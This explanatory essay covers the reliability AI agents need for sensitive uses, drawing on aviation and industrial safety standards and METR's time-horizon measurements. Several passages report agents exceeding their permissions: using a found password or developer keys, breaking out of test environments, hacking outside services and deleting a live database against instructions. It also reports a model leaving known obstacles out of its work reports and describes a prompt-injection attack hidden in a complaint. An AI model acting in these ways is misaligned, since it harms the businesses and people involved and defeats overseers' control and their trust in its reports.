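# The capability and reliability AI agents need before safe deployment in sensitive uses

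## Agents, capability and reliability

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools that can change something in the world. The tools might include a search engine, a company's order database, a payment service or a program that runs code. Most agents today are built on a large language model, a statistical model trained on vast amounts of text. Ordinary chatbots use the same kind of model. A chatbot can explain a shop's refund policy, while an agent can also pay the refund.

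Companies already use agents to write code, compile research and answer customers. Deciding whether to use them in sensitive settings is harder. A sensitive use is one in which a single failure can seriously harm people, money, rights or essential services, as in medicine, finance or running a power grid. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, interviewed people for a report on agents, and some of them expected slower adoption wherever an error could bring legal liability.

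Researchers have not settled on one definition of an AI agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveys the competing definitions and points out that even the leading developers stress different things. OpenAI emphasises that agents accomplish tasks independently, while Anthropic emphasises that the language model directs its own process and use of tools. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, treats "agenticness" as a matter of degree, which rises with the complexity of the goal and the environment, the system's ability to adapt, and how far it can run unsupervised. The ICO excludes chatbots that have no tools, although some vendors sell those as agents too. This distinction is sensible for questions of safety, because an agent can act on its own mistake, whereas a chatbot's bad advice does harm only if somebody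 acts on it.

### One refund, step by step

Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a £40 kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. According to the ICO, AI customer-service agents can already search several company systems to check whether a complaint is valid, and they could pay refunds in future.

Such an agent works in a loop. It reads the customer's message and the shop's policy, then plans to find the order, confirm the delivery date, check whether the policy covers the damage, pay the customer and reply. To call a tool, the model writes a short piece of text in a fixed format that names the tool and gives the details it needs, here the order number. Ordinary software takes that text, runs the search and adds the result to what the model reads next. The agent checks the result (the order exists, the price was £40, the parcel arrived six days ago) and continues to the next step,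 until it has paid the customer or passed the case to a member of staff.

The ICO sorts these activities into four "capabilities": perception, planning, action, and learning and memory. Below, the word has the narrower meaning of how well an agent does a task.

Each turn of the loop can go wrong in a different way. Lassiter and Bent describe a benchmark by Vyatkin and colleagues that counts a response as correct only if every tool and detail matches the right answer, or if the task needed no tool and the agent called none. This strict marking is appropriate because a single wrong detail can matter. A refund request with the right tool, customer and order, but for £400 instead of £40, is almost entirely correct and still costs the shop £360.

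### The model and the deployed system

The model in this example only produces text, and the software around it turns that text into a payment. Customers deal with the deployed system, meaning the model together with the software, tools, permissions, data and human reviewers that a business uses with it.

Three shops could buy the same model and build very different refund systems. The first lets the model read orders and draft a decision, which a clerk carries out. The second connects it to the payment service with a limit of £50 per refund. The third gives it the password to the whole finance system. If the model makes a mistake, the first shop loses a little of the clerk's time, the second loses at most £50 per refund, and the third could lose much more.

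Shavit and colleagues divide responsibility along the same lines. The model developer trains the model, the system deployer builds and runs the larger system around it, and the user gives that system a goal. Where responsibility should fall depends on the setting. They suggest that more of the responsibility for a medical diagnosis agent may rest with the doctor if a hospital uses it, and with the app's developer if the public uses it as a personal diagnostic tool.

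Banks have been changing the systems around their AI models without changing the models themselves. Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) reports that large and mid-sized US banks now limit which systems their own agents can reach, which credentials they hold and how long they can run. The banks also keep passwords and activity records out of the agents' reach. These controls reduce the damage a mistake can do, though they don't make the underlying model any better at banking. A test score therefore applies only to the system that was tested, and a hospital or bank that connects the same model to different tools has to test again.

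### Two agents that both succeed nine times in ten

Capability is what an agent can achieve on a task, and developers usually measure it as an average success rate. Reliability is how consistently the agent performs across repeated runs and changed conditions, and how well it signals likely failure and limits the resulting harm. Two agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly in reliability.

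A shop that receives 1,000 refund requests a week might choose between two agents that each handle 90% of them correctly. Agent A fails on every order paid for partly with a gift card, which make up a tenth of the total, and on no others. Agent B also gets about 100 requests wrong each week, but its failures can't be predicted from the requests, and it may mishandle a case on Tuesday that it handled correctly on Monday.

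The shop can deploy Agent A with one rule that sends every gift-card order to a clerk. The clerk handles 100 requests, the agent handles 900, and no wrong refunds go out. If the share of gift-card orders rises to 30% in December, the clerk handles more requests, but the refunds are still right.

No such rule exists for Agent B. A clerk who checks 100 of its decisions at random will find about ten of the failures and miss the other 90. If she checks a share *r* of *N* requests and spots every error she looks at, 0.1 × (1 − *r*) × *N* failures remain. That number reaches zero only when she checks every request, and then the agent is doing little more than drafting.

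The shop could reduce Agent B's errors by running it three times on each request, before any money moves, and following the majority decision on whether to pay. If the runs fail independently, the chance that at least two of the three are wrong is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. That assumption is generous, because the same model reads the same confusing message three times. Even at 2.8%, 28 wrong decisions a week remain, and they are just as hard to find as the original 100. It would help more if Agent B's stated confidence dropped on exactly the requests it was about to mishandle. The shop could then send those requests to the clerk, and Agent B would be as usable as Agent A.

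The example shows why the average is a poor guide to deployment, even though Agent A is idealised. Someone had to discover the gift-card problem through testing, and real agents have some failures of each sort. In *Towards a science of AI agent reliability*, the Princeton researchers Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say that accuracy concerns how often an agent fails, while reliability concerns the nature of those failures. They divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They concede that a high enough success rate would make the pattern of failures unimportant, but they doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach it for unsupervised, high-stakes work, where the nearest comparisons are with fields such as aviation that set explicit limits on catastrophic error.

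### Assisting a person and acting alone

The same agent may be good enough as an assistant but dangerous when it acts alone. Rabanser and colleagues say assistants get a "discount" on reliability because a person reviews their output before it takes effect, whereas an autonomous agent's output takes effect directly. They contrast a coding assistant that sometimes suggests a wrong variable name, which is annoying, with an autonomous agent that manages an industrial plant with highly variable results, which is unacceptable. In a few jobs, such as creative writing, consistency is even a fault, since users don't want the same story every time.

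Shavit and colleagues compare radiology software that classifies scans, which makes a radiologist slightly more efficient, with an agent that compiles the report and asks the patient follow-up questions without supervision. The agent could free far more of the radiologist's time, but it would do so by removing the moments when the radiologist would have noticed a mistake.

The discount also depends on the reviewer, who needs the time and knowledge to disagree with the agent. Rabanser and colleagues say they know of no work that measures how agents collaborate with people on multi-step tasks.

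### Three kinds of failure

So far, "failure" has meant doing the task badly, such as paying the wrong amount or rejecting a valid claim. Two other kinds of failure can occur even when the agent is very good at its task.

An agent can complete a task by doing something that nobody permitted. If the payment service rejects the kettle refund because it exceeds the agent's limit, the agent might find a manager's password in an old file and use it. The customer would get the right amount, and the agent would pass a test that checked only the outcome. Real agents have also exceeded their permissions. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents found public information on the website of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, and went beyond their instructions by posting it elsewhere on the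 internet. In another case, agents found developer keys, a form of password for software, and used them to get data from the Department of Education, although they gathered only public information. Greater capability can make this kind of failure more likely. OpenAI has written that its earlier models stopped when they met a constraint, while a newer one often kept trying.

The remaining kind comes from outside attackers. A dishonest customer could hide an instruction in the complaint, in white text on a white background, for the agent to send £900 to a different card. Security researchers call this prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an agent reads to make it act against its user's wishes. It can work even on an agent that is competent and normally keeps to its limits.

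Shavit and colleagues use slightly different categories: failures, vulnerabilities and abuses. Their "vulnerability" is an attack by an outsider, and their "abuse" is a user directing an agent to a harmful purpose, in which case the agent may work exactly as intended. Developers test for the three kinds of failure separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's flagship model of September 2026, has separate sections on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), obeying restrictions and prompt injection. Separate tests are necessary because the remedies differ. More practice at refunds will reduce the number of wrong amounts, but it won't keep an agent from using a password that it should never have been able to reach.

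### Actions that nobody can undo

All three kinds of failure are worse when the action is irreversible. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to buy the ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. If the airline had allowed a day to cancel, the mistake might have done little harm.

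Suppose an agent gets one refund in 100 wrong and each error loses the shop £200. If payments leave at once and can't be recovered, errors cost an average of £2 per refund. Now suppose the shop holds every payment for 24 hours, and staff catch nine errors out of ten in that time and spend £2 correcting each one. The average cost falls to 0.01 × (0.9 × £2 + 0.1 × £200), or about 22p, even though the agent makes just as many errors.

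Protection against irreversible actions has to come before the agent acts. One approach is to instruct the agent. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* describes sample prompts that tell the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and keep working, but to check in before irreversible or destructive actions. This is good advice, but it works only as long as the agent follows it. A payment service that requires a clerk's approval before releasing money will block unapproved payments even if the agent ignores its instructions.

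### Late 2026

Agents now reach the top of the scale on several benchmarks that researchers designed to be hard. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November for complex professional projects such as building financial models, and that the company says it beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of multistep professional work. Agents' behaviour has not improved as much. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend) but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, which makes those reports less useful for catching errors.

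OpenAI has paused training twice this year over its agents' behaviour. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company stopped some of its training after its models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The pause that followed lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and training resumed on 1 October with internet access restricted. OpenAI also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model did not stay within its authorised scope as well as the company wanted.

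KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists break-ins at outside organisations by models from Anthropic, Google and Meta, all during evaluations. Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs. Tests of hacking skill differ greatly from commercial tasks such as handling refunds, and these incidents do not establish a failure rate for agents in ordinary commercial use. Reuters' banking sources said no bank had so far suffered such an incident.

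Still, a count of known incidents includes only those that someone has noticed. In October, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported on cases involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them as critical, and did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

The latest pause had a different cause. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next one by six weeks, to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that he described the delay as a proactive step not prompted by any particular safety or security risk.

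## How reliable an agent must be for sensitive uses

Aviation, nuclear power and the chemical industry already limit how often dangerous machines may fail. Their engineers base each limit on the harm a failure could cause. In aviation, a fault that inconveniences passengers may happen often, but one that brings down the aircraft should not happen in the life of the fleet. These limits give a rough sense of how reliable agents should be, although engineers chose them for machines that can fail in far fewer ways.

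### One catastrophic failure in a billion hours

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guide for makers of large aircraft, sorts failures by their worst effects and sets a permitted average probability per flight hour for each class.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Permitted probability per flight hour, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) |
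| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people other than the crew | 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) |

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the last figure by starting from the objective for all of an aircraft's systems together, which is less than one accident in 10 million hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

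Suppose a manufacturer sells 1,000 aircraft and each flies 3,000 hours a year for 30 years. The fleet flies 90 million hours, so a failure condition exactly at the limit has about a 9% chance of ever occurring. If all 100 conditions were exactly at the limit, the standard would still allow about nine fatal accidents over the fleet's lifetime.

The FAA treats its figures for failure rates as guidelines, and a calculated rate that meets them is some evidence of safety but not necessarily enough. With narrow exceptions, a design must not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however rare the manufacturer believes that failure to be. The analysis must also cover design mistakes, errors the crew could reasonably make, and common causes that could disable several components at once.

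The agency requires particular design features or specific demonstrations of reliability for certain cabin safety equipment, instead of a failure probability, because emergency evacuations vary too much for anyone to calculate how likely the equipment is to fail in one. An agent's open-ended work is similarly hard to predict. A regulator who cannot estimate how often an agent will encounter a misleading medical record can still require that the agent be unable to prescribe opioids.

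### Failures per demand and failures per hour

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic and programmable systems that perform safety functions, such as shutting down a plant when the pressure rises too high. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), and SIL 4 is the strictest. *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026), by the certification company Intertek, gives the standard's target ranges.

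| Level | Dangerous failures per demand (low demand) | Dangerous failures per hour (high or continuous demand) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

One column covers low-demand functions, which have to act no more than once a year, and the other covers high-demand and continuous functions. Intertek's example of a low-demand function is a household smoke alarm, which senses the air constantly but may wait years for a fire, so the relevant measure is the chance that it fails when a fire comes. A high-demand function acts more than once a year, and a continuous one keeps the equipment safe as part of normal operation. For both, engineers count dangerous failures per hour.

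The columns roughly agree at the boundary between them, which is one demand a year. At that rate, a function that fails on one demand in ten fails about 0.1 times a year. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, close to the upper limit for SIL 1 in the right-hand column.

This matters for agents because a benchmark success rate is measured per demand, and an agent with a high rate can still fail often if it acts often. For example, an agent might adjust valves at a waterworks 100 times an hour and make a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 adjustments. That failure rate would fall within SIL 3 for a function that acts once a year. But at 100 adjustments an hour, the agent makes a dangerous mistake every 100 hours on average, or 10⁻² per hour, which is a thousand times the upper limit for SIL 1. To get below that limit, it would have to make fewer than one dangerous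 mistake in 10 million adjustments.

### From a tolerable accident rate to a target

IEC 61511 (IEC, 2003), a related standard for the process industries, sets out how to choose a level. The plant's owner lists the hazardous events, estimates how likely and how harmful each would be, and works out how much further the risk must be reduced. The owner then divides that reduction among several layers of protection. The share assigned to an electronic safety function determines its SIL.

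Suppose a chemical tank's control system lets the pressure rise dangerously once every five years, or 0.2 times a year, and the owner will tolerate one explosion in 100,000 years. The risk must fall by a factor of 0.2 ÷ 10⁻⁵, or 20,000. An independent mechanical relief valve that fails once in 100 demands reduces the risk by a factor of 100. An electronic shutdown system must reduce it by a further factor of 200, so it can fail at most once in 200 demands, which corresponds to safety integrity level (SIL) 2.

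Now suppose an AI agent takes over the control system, and the pressure rises dangerously once a month. The valve and the shutdown are unchanged, but they face 60 times as many demands, so the expected rate of explosions climbs from one in 100,000 years to about one in 1,700. A company can't treat an agent as harmless just because there is a separate safety system. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, similarly says that engineers have to count failures of ordinary control equipment that increase the demands on a safety system.

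Where the analysis calls for SIL 4, the IEC asks engineers to consider changing the process to make it inherently safer, or adding layers of protection, because such high performance is difficult to achieve and maintain. The same reasoning favours removing an agent's dangerous powers over trying to build an agent that almost never misuses them. Any added layers must be independent, and the standard requires an assessment of whether a single cause could defeat several of them.

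### Medicine: renewing prescriptions in Utah

In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. Renewals are a relatively safe task to start with because a doctor has already chosen the drug. But a renewal can still cause serious harm if the patient has since developed kidney disease, become pregnant or started another medicine that interacts with the drug.

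In the pilot, physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system may issue renewals in that class on its own. The pilot excludes controlled drugs such as opioid painkillers. Reviewing each class separately is sensible, since a system that handles blood-pressure tablets well may handle blood thinners poorly. But 250 checks will reveal only fairly common faults and would probably miss one that occurs once in 1,000 renewals.

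Doctronic has reported that its system's treatment plans matched those of physicians in 496 of 500 urgent-care cases (99.2%). The system's failure rate could be lower or higher than 0.8%, because the physician may have been wrong in the four cases where they differed, and both may have made the same mistake in some of the cases where they agreed. Urgent care is also a different job from renewing a long-standing prescription. The rate of harmful renewals, broken down by severity of harm, would be much better evidence of whether the system should work alone.

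### Banking: a gap in the guidance

A bank's agent could pay the wrong person, reject a sound loan application or close an alert about illegal trading. Banks already have an established discipline, called model risk management, for dealing with losses from faulty or misused models. In April 2026 the US federal banking agencies issued new guidance on it, SR 26-2. According to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI from its scope.

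The exclusion does not free a bank from its other legal duties, so a bank that wrongly refuses a loan is still legally responsible, whatever software made the decision. But the exclusion does leave banks and their examiners without shared expectations for testing agents. Hsu, who formerly led a federal bank regulator as Acting Comptroller of the Currency, and colleagues argue that supervisors lack even a common vocabulary for comparing one bank's agents with another's. They fear that a serious incident could force regulators into a crude response before a common framework exists. Their working draft promotes a framework of their own, so they have an interest in finding a gap, but the problem they describe is real.

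Companies have adopted agents without waiting for the guidance. Hsu and colleagues cite BNY, a large US bank, which says 20,000 of its employees are building agents on an internal platform. DBS, a Singaporean bank, has agents that draft corporate credit assessments for about 1,500 employees. The payments company Stripe reports merging more than 1,300 code changes a week that agents produced and people reviewed. These figures show how widely the companies use agents, but not how often the agents are wrong.

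Some agents have much more freedom than others. In one of the draft's examples, a loan agent collects an applicant's credit history and fills in the form but stops for approval before each change to the bank's records. In another, a card-fraud system approves or declines payments within milliseconds, too fast for a person to review each decision. It can act only within preset rules, and most of its errors cost fairly little to correct. An agent with the same error rate and the authority to move a corporate client's deposits would require much stronger evidence before deployment.

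### Critical infrastructure: limits on trust in software

Power stations and chemical plants have the most precise requirements of the four uses because their regulators have dealt with safety software for decades. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, says they should generally accept no claim better than three failures in ten demands on a computer-based system, unless the plant's operator can justify a lower figure.

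The ONR considers one failure in 10,000 demands the best reliability that can be justifiably claimed for any single computer-based safety system, even with excellent evidence. It accepts that better software engineering may eventually support a stronger claim. As evidence, the developers must show high-quality work throughout, including tests of every system function, and a team independent of the suppliers must examine the finished software. If the plant needs more than one kind of safety system for its most important safety functions, and one of them uses a computer, another should work without a computer.

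The ONR wrote these expectations for conventional software, whose functions engineers can list. An agent built on a large language model would have trouble meeting them. Nobody can test every function of a system that accepts any instruction in ordinary language, and a power company that rents a model over the internet may have no right to let outsiders inspect it. Agents could still have some uses in infrastructure. An agent that drafts maintenance schedules for an engineer to approve needs far less evidence of reliability than one that can trip a reactor.

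Agents also give attackers another way into an organisation's systems. In joint guidance on agentic AI published in 2026, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) advised organisations to begin with low-risk tasks and to avoid giving agents broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. Failure rates are a poor measure of this risk because attacks, unlike the failures of a relief valve, are deliberate, and an attacker who finds one prompt injection that works can use it every time.

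### Weapons: who decides what is reliable enough

An autonomous weapon that mistakes a family car for a military vehicle can easily kill two or more people, an error that aviation would class as catastrophic. US policy on autonomous weapons is set out in Defense Department Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the directive does not require a person to approve every strike. It calls for rigorous, realistic testing but sets no numerical failure rate. Senior officials must review autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, apart from some exempt categories.

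In February 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that frontier AI systems were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. He did not rule out such weapons permanently, and said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement, but that it must be able to use the company's models for all lawful purposes.

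The two sides were therefore closer on the immediate use of such weapons than the dispute suggests. They disagreed about who should judge when the technology is ready. The directive leaves that judgement to military officials, while Anthropic wanted a limit that those officials could not lift by themselves. Neither side proposed a numerical standard for deciding when a model is reliable enough, as an aircraft manufacturer would have to.

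### Comparing agents with people

An obvious objection to strict standards is that an agent should only have to do better than the person it replaces. Nobody expects a doctor or a bank clerk to make only one serious error in a billion hours. If an agent would make fewer mistakes than people do, waiting until it is nearly perfect means accepting harm it could have prevented.

Safety engineers' figures support the objection. When a plant relies on a person to respond to an alarm, the HSE typically assumes that the operator will fail to respond correctly on one demand in ten, even in a well-designed system. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, one in 100 may be achievable. An agent that failed on one demand in 50 would fall far short of SIL 3 but would still fail only a fifth as often as the typical operator.

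A comparison between an agent and a person is fair when both face the same cases, including the difficult ones, with the same information. It also has to separate serious errors from trivial ones. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's AI coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. A junior programmer may introduce more bugs over a year without ever doing anything so damaging. The researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% can still have a good average.

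The person's job may also include more than the task in the test. A pharmacist who fills a prescription might notice that the patient at the counter is short of breath. An agent that matches the pharmacist's accuracy on written prescriptions may still miss problems like this, which the test doesn't cover.

How reliable an agent must be also depends on the safeguards around it. A plant can tolerate an operator who misses one alarm in ten because its relief valve and automatic shutdown work without him. Suppose the plant replaces him with an agent that misses only one in 50 but also runs the control system. If the agent misreads a pressure sensor, it may cause a dangerous rise in pressure and then fail to respond because of the same misreading. The plant may then be less safe, even though the agent misses fewer alarms than the operator did. The IEC warns of this risk in ordinary equipment,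 where similar components in the control and protection systems can fail from a common cause.

### Many copies of one model

Comparing an agent with humans is least informative when one model does the work of many people. If 100 doctors each renew 100 prescriptions a day and make independent errors 1% of the time, they make about 100 errors a day in total, and almost never as many as 150. If copies of a single model handle all 10,000 renewals, they might make no errors on 99 days out of 100 and get every renewal wrong on the remaining day because of a faulty update. The average is still 100 errors a day, but 10,000 patients receive the wrong prescription on the same day, and the hospitals that would treat them have no time to prepare.

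Real models fall somewhere between these extremes, and people's errors are not fully independent either. Doctors who learned from the same outdated textbook will share its mistakes. But they have different patients, habits and colleagues, and they don't all change their minds overnight, whereas an update can change every copy of a model within hours.

Shared errors also make one agent less effective at checking another. If an agent fails with probability *p*, and a share *β* of its failures have causes that would make a second copy fail too, the chance that both fail on the same case is roughly *βp* + (1 − *β*)²*p*². For an agent that fails once in 100 cases, both copies fail together once in 10,000 cases if their failures are independent (*β* = 0), but about once in 480 if a fifth of the failures have a shared cause. With an independent human checker who misses one error in ten, an error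 would get through once in 1,000 cases. In this example, a person who is ten times as fallible as the agent is a better second check than another copy of it, provided that she actually checks.

Banks face this problem when they build many agents on a shared platform. Hsu and colleagues point out that a compromised tool or overly broad permissions would affect every agent on the platform at once, and that reviewing each agent separately would not reveal this. If several banks rent the same model, a fault in it could affect the whole industry. A bank that compares its agent only with its own clerks would miss that risk, because clerks at different banks would not all make the same mistake at once.

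One advantage of uniformity is that faults are easier to correct. A developer who finds that a model misjudges a drug can correct every copy at once, whereas a hospital whose doctors make the same mistake has to retrain each of them, and some will forget. But every copy will keep making the mistake until someone notices the pattern and the developer corrects it, and the correction may introduce a new fault.

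## How errors add up over long tasks

Most jobs in medicine and finance take many steps. To prepare a loan decision, an agent has to find the right applicant, read the documents, copy figures from one system to another and apply the bank's rules. A mistake in any of these steps can ruin the result, so an agent that is very good at every step may still be unreliable at the whole job.

### A hundred steps

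Suppose a task has *n* steps, the agent gets each one right with probability *p*, and a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. The chance of getting every step right is then *pⁿ*.

| Success at each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. To complete all 100 steps without a mistake 99% of the time, it needs to be right about 99.99% of the time at each step, or make one mistake in 10,000 steps. When failures are rare, dividing the tolerable failure rate for the task by the number of steps gives nearly the same failure rate per step. Aircraft engineers similarly divide a target accident rate among 100 failure conditions.

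The formula underestimates the chance of success when the agent can recover from mistakes, for instance by correcting a mistyped search, and overestimates it when one early misunderstanding spoils everything that follows. It also requires a count of the steps, and two agents may divide the same job quite differently.

### The half-life model

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the Oxford researcher Toby Ord avoided counting steps by measuring a task's length as the time a person would need for it. He proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of that human time, however far it has already got. Statisticians call this a constant hazard rate. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so each agent has a half-life, *T*₅₀, which is the length of task it completes half the time. Its chance of completing a task of length *t* is

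S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. This would explain why an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two. If it has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

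Under the same model, the longest task an agent can do at a required success rate *q* is *T*₅₀ × log₂(1/*q*). That is about a third of the half-life for 80% success, a seventh for 90%, a seventieth for 99% and a seven-hundredth for 99.9%. Half-lives were doubling every seven months when Ord wrote. He calculated that, at that pace, agents would reach 99% success on tasks of a given length about four years after reaching 50%. If half-lives double every four months, the delay is about two years.

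Ord presented this as a rough fit to one set of software and research tasks. He did not know whether it would hold for other kinds of work.

### How METR measures time horizons

Ord's data came from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled people to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. Agents then attempt the same tasks, usually six to eight times each, and software marks every attempt as a pass or a failure. For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

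P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success, and *β* sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*), so it is much further below the 50% horizon when the curve is shallow than when it is steep.

This curve has a different rationale from Ord's. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats the length of a task much like an opponent's strength in chess, where a player's chance of winning depends on the ratio of the two strengths. With *β* = 1, an agent with a 60-minute horizon completes a 20-minute task 75% of the time (60/(60 + 20)), compared with 79% under the half-life model. The two models give similar figures near the middle of the curve, but for a ten-hour task the Bradley–Terry model gives 9% and the half-life model 0.1%.

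The horizon measures how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as how long an agent can work by itself. METR corrects this misreading in its running chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), explaining that agents usually finish several times faster than people do. The human times are also closer to a newly hired contractor's than to those of someone who knows the project.

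Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes in the March analysis by METR (2026), but an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that it could not reliably measure longer horizons with its current tasks.

METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 20 November 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

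### Claude Opus 4.5 at 99%

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 0.322 × 289, or about 93 minutes, more than three times the measured figure. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's method, had already found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while the half-life model predicts that they should be about three times shorter.

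A bank or hospital would want to know the 99% horizon, which depends almost entirely on the choice of curve. The logistic curve through both measured points has (1/4)^(1/*β*) = 27/289, so *β* is about 0.58. Its 99% horizon is 289 × (1/99)^(1/*β*), or 0.11 minutes. The table adds a Weibull curve, which engineers use for parts whose risk of failure rises or falls with age.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
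|---|---|---|
| Half-life model, from the 50% figure only | 93 minutes | about 4 minutes |
| Logistic, through both figures | 27 minutes | about 7 seconds |
| Weibull, through both figures | 27 minutes | 2 to 3 seconds |

The 99% figures are all estimates rather than measurements. The half-life model is already badly wrong at 80%, so there is little reason to trust its four-minute estimate at 99%. The seven-second estimate depends on a curve that METR knows fits short tasks poorly, because models occasionally fail very easy tasks and the curve has to flatten to account for those failures. In the March analysis, METR replaced every Opus 4.6 failure on tasks under 15 minutes with a success. Although this change only added successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubled.

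Better curve-fitting is unlikely to settle the matter. Hamilton (2026) fitted both logistic and Weibull curves to METR's data, and each was the better fit for seven models. The gap between the two curves' horizon estimates can be wider when they are fitted to all the data. In a later essay, *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord puts the Weibull's 99% horizon at a twentieth of the logistic one and concludes that horizons at 99% are deeply uncertain. METR does not publish them because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result. A hospital that needs 99% success therefore has to test the agent on its own task, with enough trials to show that failures are rare, which means a great many.

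### Whether the risk changes during a task

Ord abandoned the constant hazard rate because Hamilton's Weibull curves seemed to show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as a task goes on. If most failures come early, an agent that has survived the first hour deserves more trust, but if the risk rises over time, developers should break long jobs into shorter ones.

But a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten minutes on half of its tasks and ten hours on the rest. It succeeds at 74% of ten-minute tasks, 47% of one-hour tasks and 44% of two-hour tasks. Its success rate falls steeply and then levels off, as if the agent became less likely to fail the longer it worked, although its risk of failure per minute on any given task is constant. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that METR's curves cannot distinguish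 these cases, however precise the curves are.

Zhao's preprint finds no evidence in METR's repeated runs of the same tasks that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. For the five strongest models in the older data, the runs suggest that the risk rises, but this depends on several assumptions that can't be verified from the data. The result for the newer data depends on whether METR timed people on the tasks or estimated how long they would take. For now, an hour of good work by an agent is not a good reason for a developer to relax the checks on it.

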